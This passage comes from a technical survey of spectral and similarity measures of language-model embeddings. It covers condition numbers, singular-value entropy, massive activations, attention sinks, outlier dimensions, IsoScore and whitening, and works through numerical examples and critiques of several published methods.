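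*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tracks centred and uncentred versions side by side. For a matrix $Z$ of $N$ embeddings with mean $\bar z$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they are related by

$$\frac{Z^\top Z}{N} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\Sigma + \bar z\,\bar z^\top$$

The uncentred spectrum comes from the left-hand side and the centred one from $\Sigma$. The last term has rank 1, so the mean adds at most one direction, but that direction can be much stronger than all the others when the token vectors lie in a narrow cone. The uncentred spectrum is therefore the right choice for measuring how strongly tokens share a direction, while the centred one is better for measuring whether their differences are spread evenly.

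### Text length and numerical floors

The number of tokens in a text limits its singular-value entropy. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the entropy of a 20-token sentence can't exceed $\ln 20 = 3.00$, while that of a large corpus sample can reach $\ln 4{,}096 = 8.32$. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) divides the effective rank of centred data by the number of dimensions. This ratio works for a large sample, but a 20-token sentence can't score above 0.005.

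Dividing the entropy by its maximum for the text puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1, but doesn't remove the effect of length. If 20 unit tokens all have pairwise cosines of 0.9, the largest singular value is $\sqrt{18.1}$ and the other 19 are $\sqrt{0.1}$. The table compares these 20 tokens with the four tokens at the same similarity.

| Measure at $c = 0.9$ | 4 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
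| Condition number | 6.08 | 13.5 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Same, with squared values | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The tokens of the longer text are exactly as similar to one another as those of the shorter text, but its spectrum looks more even by one entropy and less even by the other entropy and the condition number. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same texts, though different tokenisers may still split them into different numbers of tokens.

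The way software handles very small singular values affects the condition number most. If two tokens are identical and the text has no more tokens than dimensions, the smallest singular value is zero and the condition number should be infinite. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors may instead produce a value in the millions, which depends more on the computer's precision than on the text. Centring a text that has no more tokens than dimensions always creates such a zero, as in the four-token example. Computing all $d$ eigenvalues of the covariance matrix also produces a zero when the text has fewer than $d$ tokens.

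The entropy is much less sensitive than the condition number to very small singular values, because a share close to zero adds almost nothing to it. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* adds $10^{-7}$ to every share, which would raise the entropy by only about 0.002 for a thousand zero shares. By contrast, any positive floor on the smallest singular value sets an upper limit on the condition number.

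### The effective condition number

A single near-duplicate token can greatly increase the condition number. If a fifth token with a cosine of 0.999 to one of four perpendicular tokens is added, the condition number rises from 1 to about 45, because the small difference between the two near-copies determines the smallest singular value.

Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, proposed a repair. They round the effective rank down to a whole number $r$ and replace the smallest singular value with the $r$-th:

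$$\kappa_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_r}, \qquad r = \lfloor e^H \rfloor$$

This drops the weakest directions, which they regard as likely noise, without a manually chosen cut-off. For the five tokens, the effective rank is 4.08, so $r = 4$ and the effective condition number is only 1.41.

The effective condition number fails when the spectrum is close to collapse. With four equally similar tokens, it is 6.08 at $c = 0.9$, the same as the ordinary condition number. At $c = 0.99$ the effective rank is 1.70, so $r = 1$ and the formula divides $\sigma_1$ by itself, giving 1, the same value as for a perfectly even spectrum. This happens whenever the effective rank is below 2, so the measure is unreliable for over-smoothed texts.

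Dubossarsky and colleagues wanted to use condition numbers to predict how well word vectors from two languages can be matched. They expected matching to be less reliable when a small disturbance in the vectors can have a large effect. For each language, they computed the condition number of a centred table of 300-dimensional vectors for the 200,000 most frequent words. They then combined the condition numbers of each pair of languages using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number. For example, the harmonic mean of 10 and 100 is about 18.

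They also computed a spectrum gap, the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the two languages' singular values. They used the 40 largest values for word translation and all of them for the other tasks. The table shows the strength of each measure's correlation with performance, and all the correlations are negative. The word-translation rows are for the standard supervised method.

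| Task | Language pairs | Condition number | Effective condition number | Spectrum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word translation, PanLex | 420 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Word translation, MUSE | 108 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Word translation, Google Translate dictionaries | 28 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Machine translation | 54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Parsing | 930 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 840 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

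Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that dropping the smallest singular values reduces noise, but the evidence is mixed. Dropping them clearly helps on two word-translation sets, one of which has only 28 pairs, but hurts on the third and makes little difference on the other tasks. The spectrum gap beats the effective condition number in four of the six rows, so the singular values between the extremes evidently carry useful information.

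### From the partition function to the condition number

Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, offer a derivation that connects the condition number to an older definition of anisotropy. It starts from the partition function that Arora and colleagues introduced for word vectors in 2016. For $n$ embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a direction $a$ of length 1, this function is

$$Z(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(a \cdot z_i)$$

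The isotropy score in the Coupled Adam experiments is the smallest value of this sum over all directions divided by the largest. Anisotropy is the inverse of that score.

No simple formula gives the best and worst directions, so Zang and colleagues approximate each exponential by the first terms of its Taylor series, $e^x \approx 1 + x + x^2/2$:

$$Z(a) \approx n + \sum_i a \cdot z_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (a \cdot z_i)^2$$

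They assume that the embeddings have mean zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is $n/2$ times the variance along $a$. This variance is largest along the first eigenvector of the covariance matrix, where it equals the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and smallest along the last, where it equals $\lambda_{\min}$. After division by $n$, the anisotropy is approximately

$$\frac{1 + \lambda_{\max}/2}{1 + \lambda_{\min}/2}$$

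Zang and colleagues then define anisotropy as $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, the condition number of the covariance matrix. This definition does not follow from the approximation. If the embeddings have length 1, their variances sum to at most 1, so the approximation cannot exceed 1.5, while the condition number has no upper limit.

One cloud can have a lower anisotropy than another but a higher condition number. For example, a cloud with eigenvalues from 0.5 down to 0.0001 has an approximate anisotropy of 1.25 and a condition number of 5,000. A cloud with eigenvalues from 0.2 down to 0.000001 has an approximate anisotropy of 1.10 and a condition number of 200,000.

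The 1s in the fraction are negligible only if the variances are large in every direction, but the Taylor approximation is inaccurate when variances are large. For projections of 5 and −5, the exponentials average 74, while the Taylor approximation gives 13.5. The derivation supports using the covariance spectrum to study anisotropy, but it gives no particular reason to choose the ratio of the spectrum's largest and smallest values.

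A further problem comes from a term that Zang and colleagues add to keep the smallest eigenvalue above zero. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} Z^\top Z + \alpha I, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-8}$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the embeddings. The added term raises every eigenvalue by $10^{-8}$. They compute the measure separately for each text and average over 800 texts. A centred text with no more tokens than dimensions has at least one zero eigenvalue, which becomes exactly $10^{-8}$. Its condition number is then about $10^8$ times its largest eigenvalue, and the rest of the spectrum has no effect on it.

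In the four-token example, scaling the tokens to length 1 and then centring them gives a largest eigenvalue of $(1-c)/4$. The condition number falls from 25 million at $c = 0$ to 2.5 million at $c = 0.9$, so the tokens appear less anisotropic as they become more alike. Centring the tokens first and then scaling them to length 1 gives a condition number of about 33 million at every $c$ below 1.

The same term may partly explain the spectra that Zang and colleagues describe, which have a few strong directions followed by many weak ones with nearly constant eigenvalues. They interpret the weak directions as noise, but for texts with fewer tokens than dimensions, the added term alone would produce such a plateau. Any correlation between their measure and a model's capability is therefore hard to interpret, because it is uncertain what the measure detects.

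They also use a spectral entropy, $-\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$, for which they cite Roy and Vetterli. Unlike the original, it doesn't divide the eigenvalues by their sum, so it changes with the scale of the embeddings.

### BERT's full-rank but skewed spectra

Results from BERT support Shi and colleagues' objection that rank is too coarse a measure. In *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2022) computed the singular values of BERT's token matrices in different layers. None were zero, so the matrices had full rank, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues later reported for complete models. But the spectra became more skewed with depth, with a few large singular values and many small ones.

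On sentences from a grammar benchmark, the share of small singular values grew from layer to layer until the last, which partly reversed the trend. Yan and colleagues attribute the reversal to training on the benchmark's labels, which affects the last layer most directly. When they compared layers 0, 7 and 12 on a paraphrase benchmark, the median of the normalised singular values fell from 0.12 to 0.0397, while the average cosine similarity between tokens rose.

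A theorem in the same paper shows that every token lies within a distance $\sigma_{k+1}$ of the space spanned by the first $k$ singular directions. This explains how a full-rank matrix can be nearly collapsed. For example, four unit tokens with pairwise cosines of 0.99 form a rank-4 matrix with $\sigma_2 = 0.1$, so they all lie within 0.1 of a single line.

Yan and colleagues treat a skewed spectrum as a sign of how uniform the tokens are, because skew and uniformity increase together. This relationship is partly a mathematical necessity. For tokens of length 1, the first direction's share of the sum of squared singular values is at least the average cosine over all $m^2$ pairs, including each token with itself. If the average cosine is 0.9, that share must be at least 90%. Yan and colleagues also don't compare spectra across texts, so anisotropy could explain part of the skew.

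### The spectrum of GPT-2's embedding table

A vocabulary table has far more rows than columns, so text length is no longer a problem. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) centred GPT-2's table of 50,257 embeddings, each with 768 dimensions, and computed its spectrum. About 10 to 30 singular values stood clearly above the rest, which formed a nearly flat bulk.

Seddik interprets the large values as signal and the bulk as noise that is equally strong in all directions. If a table of this size contained only such noise, with independent entries of equal variance, random matrix theory predicts that its largest singular value would be only about 1.28 times its smallest.

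The paper's comparison is a weaker test. It uses a more general law that allows the noise to be stronger in some directions, and it estimates those strengths from the same table. Because the table has about 65 rows per column, the predicted curve must lie close to the data whether or not the bulk is noise, so the good fit is weak evidence that the bulk contains no information. In either case, a few strong directions are separated from the bulk.

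The choice between squared and unsquared values matters even more for a spectrum of this shape than for four tokens. Suppose 20 singular values are ten times as large as the other 748, which are all equal. The condition number is 10, and would still be 10 if there were one large value or 500. The effective rank is 583 with unsquared singular values, which suggests that the table uses most of its 768 dimensions, but 96 with squared ones, which suggests that it uses about an eighth of them.

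## When do these measures contradict each other?

Token similarity, the condition number and singular-value entropy depend on different features of a token matrix, so they can give completely contradictory results for the same text. Four tokens are enough to produce a conflict. The conflict that matters most in practice occurs when one token has a very long vector, because many decoders produce such a vector for the first token of every text.

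### Three conflicts with four tokens

Each row below describes a text of four tokens. All token embeddings have length 1 except in the last row, and the entropy uses unsquared singular values.

| Tokens | Token similarity | Condition number | Entropy (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x, x, -x, -x$ | −0.33 | infinite | 0 |
| Two with cosine 0.999, two perpendicular to them and to each other | 0.17 | 45 | 1.13 |
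| All perpendicular, with lengths 100, 1, 1 and 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.16 |

Suppose two of a text's four tokens have the embedding $x$ and the other two have $-x$. Two of the six cosines are 1 and four are −1, so the average is −1/3. This is the lowest average possible for four tokens, which suggests that they are as distinct as possible. Yet they all lie on one line, so the matrix has rank one and the entropy of its singular values is 0, the same as for four identical tokens. The average cosine doesn't show that the text uses a single direction, while the entropy stays the same if any $x$ is replaced with $-x$.

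Four unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron also have a token similarity of −1/3, but their effective rank is 3. Averaging the squared cosines distinguishes the two texts, giving 1 for the opposite tokens and 1/9 for the tetrahedron. For $m$ token vectors of length 1, this average and the participation ratio can be computed from each other, because the sum of $\sigma_k^4$ equals the sum of squared cosines over all $m^2$ pairs.

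Yusupov and colleagues describe the same problem with a two-token text, "Good bad", whose vectors are $v$ and $-v$. They treat its rank of one as a false alarm and expect such cases in practice because antonyms tend to have opposite vectors. Opposite vectors seem unlikely before centring, since almost all cosines in a narrow cone are positive. Centring makes them common, and if a text has only two tokens and they differ, their centred vectors are exactly opposite.

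In the text with two near-duplicates, only one of the six pairs is similar, so token similarity is low. The singular values are 1.41, 1, 1 and 0.03, and the effective rank of 3.1 matches the three distinct tokens. But the near-duplicates alone raise the condition number to 45. Four tokens whose cosines are all 0.998 have the same condition number, but their entropy is only 0.30. The condition number alone therefore can't distinguish one pair of near-duplicates from an almost complete collapse.

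The text with one long token has a token similarity of 0 because cosines don't depend on length. Its spectrum is very uneven because the long token accounts for nearly all of the largest singular value. Squaring the singular values lowers the entropy further, from 0.16 to 0.003. Scaling every token to length 1 removes the conflict because all four singular values and the condition number become 1, and the entropy reaches its maximum. This scaling doesn't help with opposite tokens or near-duplicates, which already have length 1 in the table.

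### How the first token becomes so long

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a decoder activation whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, and at most four of them are massive. These always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline.

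In one such layer, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. If the two largest belong to one token, that token's vector has a length of about 3,000. An ordinary token's vector, with 4,096 coordinates of typical size, has a length of only about 20. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the longest vector would then account for about 96% of the sum of squared singular values, whatever directions the other 999 pointed in.

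The same numbers also suggest that two tokens point in the same direction. The ratio of the two largest values is 1.69 and that of the next two is 1.68, as one would expect if each pair belonged to one token and the tokens shared a direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* confirms that such tokens have cosines close to 1 with one another in Llama 2 7B. Scaling them to length 1 therefore removes the conflict caused by their length but leaves them as near-duplicates, which can cause another. The entropy recovers, but the condition number can remain high because one full stop has nearly the same vector as another token.

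The paper traces the tokens with long vectors to a feed-forward layer near the start of the network. For these tokens, the non-linear function in Llama's feed-forward layer barely changes its input, so the layer's output grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. Few token vectors point in that direction, but attention moves the first token's vector towards it in nearly every text. Residual connections then carry the large values through the middle layers, until a late block adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

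*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the jump happens within one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector then kept almost the same length and direction through the later middle layers, even for different inputs. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the jump to one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward part, which triggers the jump when its value passes a threshold. The two accounts agree if the amplified direction lies mostly along that coordinate.

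### Attention sinks

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. It often puts it on an attention sink, regardless of that token's meaning. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appeared.

Normalisation helps explain the connection. Suppose a token has one coordinate of 2,000, one of 1,000 and 4,094 of about 0.3. Dividing by the root mean square, about 35, gives values of 57, 29 and 0.009. The small coordinates, which hold almost everything specific to the token, are now close to zero, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text, and an attention head can learn queries that match it.

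The model depends on these large values, but they act mainly as constants. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at one layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over 100 texts left perplexity and accuracy almost unchanged.

However, sinks can form without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio measures how strongly attention concentrates on sinks.

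| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

The size of the largest activation varies 80-fold, while perplexity stays between 9.5 and 10.4. Differences in unscaled spectra between models can therefore reflect the models' normalisation and optimiser settings more than how distinct their tokens are.

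### Compression valleys

In many decoders, the entropy of the token matrix falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute it to the length of the first token. Let $M$ be that token's squared length and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Their theorem states that

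$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token, $x_0$.

The proof uses only the definition of the first singular value, whose square is the largest sum of the tokens' squared projections onto any single direction. In the direction of the first token, that token contributes $M$, and each other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$. The square of the first singular value is therefore at least the sum of these contributions.

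Dividing by the total, $M + R$, gives a lower bound on the first direction's share of the squared singular values:

$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

For a matrix of rank $r$, the entropy of the squared values is then at most

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

which corresponds to spreading the remaining share evenly over the other directions. For the four perpendicular tokens with lengths 100, 1, 1 and 1, $M = 10{,}000$, $R = 3$ and $\alpha = 0$. The bound gives an entropy of 0.003, which is the exact value.

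The theorem shows that a dominant singular value can have two causes. The first token's vector can be very long, which makes $c$ large, or the other tokens' vectors can lie close to the line through that vector, which brings $\alpha$ close to 1. Only the second cause makes the tokens similar. In the middle layers of the models where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared $\alpha R$ with $M$, $\alpha R$ was much smaller than $M$, so the valley came mostly from the length of the first token's vector.

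They tested this on six decoders from five families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Where the first token's vector grew 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, the entropy fell and the token became an attention sink for most heads. From one layer to the next, changes in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but were tested on only one problem. In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start out long and all but the first shrink, which produces the same imbalance.

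The paper tested causation by removing the first feed-forward part's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token then stayed within twice the length of the others, the sinks disappeared, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits but also labels them as normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.5 bits would be an effective rank of only 1.4, leaving the altered model's tokens close to a single line, whereas 0.5 as a fraction of the maximum would mean a fairly broad spectrum.

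This intervention may also change much more than the geometry, because Llama 2 7B performed so badly without its massive activations. A less disruptive test would leave the model intact and recompute the entropy after scaling the token vectors to length 1, or after leaving out the first token. Scaling also better matches how the model works, because with pre-normalisation no layer operates directly on the unscaled matrix whose entropy is so low.

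*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) provides a partial test by computing effective rank in two ways across 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. Effective rank computed from the token covariance reached its minimum between the first and last layers in 99.97% of cases. This fell to 91.3% when the centred tokens were scaled to equal length. The paper concludes that normalisation affects the size of the dip more than its existence. But the minimum of 32 values in random order would fall between the two ends 94% of the time, so 91.3% is no evidence of a dip. The average rise from the minimum to the last layer, 15.9 with scaling and 23.2 without, is more informative, though the two scales may not be comparable.

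First tokens may also explain the scores near 1 that Razzhigaev's group found in decoders, if they are the very long vectors suggested earlier. If a batch of 4,096 tokens includes eight first tokens whose vectors have length 3,000, and the other vectors have length 20, those eight account for about 98% of the variance even after centring.

### Outlier dimensions

Scaling each token to length 1 doesn't help when the same coordinate is large in most tokens. Such a coordinate is called an outlier dimension, whereas a massive activation is a single number at one token. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them contained massive activations.

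Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine. The cosine is a sum over coordinates,

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

so averaging each term over many random pairs divides the average cosine exactly among the coordinates. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, all of it from the first coordinate. On the other two coordinates, the vectors are perpendicular.

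The table is based on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. Its last column gives the squared correlation between the pairs' cosines with and without the three coordinates that contribute most. A low value means that these three coordinates largely determine which pairs count as similar.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | From the top coordinate | From the top three | Squared correlation without them |
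|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 0.95 |

The last two columns measure different problems. A coordinate that is 100 in every token raises all cosines towards 1 but hardly affects which pairs are most similar. A coordinate that varies widely but averages zero determines that ranking without raising the average cosine. In these transformers, a few coordinates both raise the average and determine the ranking.

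Cosine similarity can depend almost entirely on certain coordinates, and these often matter little to the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine made almost no difference. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on the output was smaller.

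The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Some of these coordinates may therefore have large variance because of massive activations, which Sun and colleagues later found at GPT-2's first token. Dominant coordinates and massive activations are defined differently, but a statistic computed over all tokens can combine their effects.

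### What standardising reveals, and what it hides

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. To test whether this makes cosines more meaningful, Timkey and van Schijndel compared them with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by its average embedding over at least 200 sentences.

Standardising brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. The later layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. A few coordinates had distorted the cosine, which evidently explains much of why earlier studies found that the last layers represent word meaning poorly. Centring alone was enough to correct the distortion in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still varied far more than the rest.

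*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. Cosine did best when the variance was spread evenly across directions. When a few directions dominated, measures based on the ranking of coordinates or on absolute differences did about 20% better than cosine on average. Removing the dominant directions restored cosine's performance, but only in encoders whose variance had been uneven.

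A direction shared by many embeddings can be spread over many coordinates, so Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion that anisotropy is essentially an artefact of a few coordinates is too general. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) reports both concentrated and spread-out anisotropy in the output layers of multilingual encoders. In XLM-R, one coordinate contributed 0.89 of an average cosine of 0.99 between sentence vectors. In multilingual BERT, the average was 0.61, but the seven outlier coordinates together contributed only about 0.10.

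Standardising also depends on the choice of axes. If two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the cloud has variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along its diagonals, and standardising does not change them. Standardising can therefore repair a similarity score but does not measure anisotropy, because it removes the mean and equalises the coordinates' variances whatever they were before, and it can still leave the spectrum very uneven.

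### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues compute IsoScore from the covariance matrix. Let $\lambda$ be the list of variances along the cloud's $n$ principal directions. They scale this list to length $\sqrt n$ and measure its distance from a list of ones:

$$\delta = \frac{\left\|\sqrt{n}\,\lambda/\|\lambda\| - \mathbf{1}\right\|}{\sqrt{2(n - \sqrt n)}}$$

This defect is 0 for a ball and 1 for a line. A further formula converts it into a score that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in even use:

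$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\left(n - \delta^2(n - \sqrt n)\right)^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

Substituting $\delta$ simplifies this considerably:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{D - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $D$ is the participation ratio of the variances. With variances of 3 and 1 in two dimensions, $D$ is 16/10 = 1.6 and IsoScore is 0.6. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio, an established measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

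Rudman and colleagues set six requirements for a measure of isotropy. It should not depend on the mean, overall scale or rotation of the points. It should fall as the variance in one direction grows beyond the others, rise with the number of dimensions in use, and not change greatly because of a small subset of points. IsoScore met all six requirements. The average cosine met only the rotation requirement, and the approximate partition-function score met two.

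These failures count against the older measures only if isotropy means even variance. The average cosine instead measures how much the embeddings point in a shared direction. The round cloud far from the origin in the earlier example has even variance but a high average cosine.

On Wikipedia text, every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT had an IsoScore below 0.18, and the scores didn't fall noticeably with depth. Long tokens could explain some of the low values. Suppose tokens of length 1 are spread evenly across all directions in 768 dimensions, except that one in a thousand has length 50 and points in a fixed direction. IsoScore falls from 1 to about 0.001, because squaring the variances makes the long tokens count even more than they do in the entropy. The requirement about small subsets doesn't cover this case, since the test for it used no extremely long points.

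Rudman and colleagues also found that IsoScore needs orders of magnitude more points than dimensions. When $N$ points are drawn from a perfectly even normal distribution in $n$ dimensions, random variation makes their measured variances unequal, and IsoScore is roughly $1/(1 + n/N)$. It is 0.5 with as many points as dimensions, 0.91 with ten times as many and 0.99 with a hundred times as many. With 5,000 tokens per layer, as in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, points from such a distribution in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.55. A single text of 20 tokens in 768 dimensions can't score above 0.023.

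They suggest that sampling noise also explains why earlier studies, some using only 1,000 pairs, reported higher average cosines than they found with 250,000 pairs. This is unlikely. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, whatever the dimension. A large difference must come from something else, such as the choice of tokens.

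Interpreting a published score also requires knowing its formula. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* describes IsoScore as based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spectrum. This divergence equals $\ln n$ minus the entropy of the variances. If the score falls in proportion to that divergence, a cloud that uses 28 of 768 dimensions evenly scores 0.50, whereas the original IsoScore formula gives 0.035.

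### A procedure for measuring

The following steps separate length, shared direction and evenness, so that a conflict between measures becomes informative.

1. Choose the tokens to suit the question. For over-smoothing, use the tokens of one text and average the results over many texts of similar length. For anisotropy, draw tokens from many texts, ideally at least a hundred times as many as there are dimensions. Leave out padding, and report results with and without the first token and any other tokens with massive activations.
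2. Report the longest token's length divided by the median length, then scale every token to length 1. If the unscaled spectrum is also of interest, report it separately.
3. Measure the shared direction before centring. To measure how evenly the differences spread, subtract a mean taken over many texts, not the text's own mean. Don't standardise the coordinates, but report how much of the average cosine comes from the top three.
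4. Compute two baselines in the same layer. One is the average cosine between tokens of different texts. The other is the spectrum of a matrix with the same number of tokens, each from a different text, which also accounts for the effect of text length on the entropy.
5. For each text, give token similarity together with the effective rank, and state whether the singular values are squared. A low token similarity with a low effective rank points to opposite tokens or separate clusters. Add the condition number only as a check for near-duplicates, which a high value alongside a high effective rank would indicate. For the sample from many texts, give the average cosine together with IsoScore or the participation ratio.

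## What happens to the measures when sentence embeddings are improved?

Search systems often represent a sentence or document with one vector, called a sentence embedding. This can be the average of the text's token vectors or the vector of one chosen token. Whitening, direct changes to the singular values, and contrastive learning all improve such vectors after pretraining. (Coupled Adam and the dispersion loss of Liu and colleagues instead change how the language model is trained.) Researchers often attribute the gains to less anisotropy or less over-smoothing.

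### Why high cosines make search harder

A search system ranks documents by their cosine similarity to the query, so changing every cosine from $x$ to $0.9 + 0.1x$ would not change the ranking. High cosines are therefore harmless by themselves, but the large shared component that usually causes them is harmful.

Suppose all vectors share the component (10, 0, 0), and the query is (10, 1, 0). One document is (10, 3, 0), so its individual part points the same way as the query's. The other is (10, 0, 0.5), and its individual part is perpendicular to the query's. The cosines are 0.982 for the first document and 0.994 for the second, so the unrelated document ranks higher. After centring, which subtracts the shared component, the cosines are 1 and 0. When the shared component is long, cosine similarity in effect measures the distance between individual parts rather than the angle between them,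 which favours documents whose individual parts are short.

### The semantic textual similarity test

Researchers usually score repairs on semantic textual similarity (STS). People rate how similar the two sentences of each pair are in meaning, and the score is Spearman's rank correlation between these ratings and the model's cosines. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

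where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between pair $i$'s rank by rating and its rank by cosine. Papers multiply it by 100 and often average it over seven datasets, including the STS Benchmark (STS-B) and SICK-R.

If people rate three sentence pairs 5, 3 and 1, and their cosines are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the correlation is 1. Swapping the last two cosines lowers it to 0.5. A high average cosine therefore can't lower an STS score unless the order of the pairs also changes.

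BERT's starting STS score depends heavily on how the sentence vector is formed. The average is 31.4 in *Generative or Contrastive?* (2022), which uses the special token at the start of each text, 56.70 in Gao, Yao and Chen's *SimCSE* (2021), which uses the mean of the first and last layers, and 62.97 in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. Gains can therefore be compared only within one set-up. *Generative or Contrastive?* also notes that good STS scores don't necessarily go with good retrieval.

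### Whitening

Whitening gives a set of vectors equal variance in every direction. Su and colleagues brought it to sentence embeddings in 2021. For $N$ sentence vectors $e_i$, written as rows, the steps are:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_i - \mu)^\top(e_i - \mu)$.
2. Factor the covariance matrix as $C = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal directions and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds their variances.
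3. Replace each vector $e$ with $(e - \mu)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$.

The last step, whitening, centres the vector, rotates it onto the principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 and 1. The centred vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, mostly because of the first coordinate. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

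Whitening can also shorten the vectors if only the first $k$ columns of $U\Lambda^{-1/2}$ are kept. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses this option when choosing training examples. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, whitened BERT vectors averaged 67.63 on STS with all 768 dimensions and 67.67 with 256.

Whitening, by construction, gives the vectors used to fit it ideal scores (a condition number of 1, maximum entropy and an IsoScore of 1), but these scores don't measure whether the vectors still carry meaning. If $N \le d + 1$ sentences have affinely independent embeddings in $d$ dimensions, whitening in the directions that have any variance gives every pair the same cosine, $-1/(N-1)$. With 500 such sentences in 768 dimensions, paraphrases and unrelated sentences would all have a cosine of about −0.002. Whitening therefore needs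 many more vectors than dimensions, and it can't usefully repair the token matrix of one short text.

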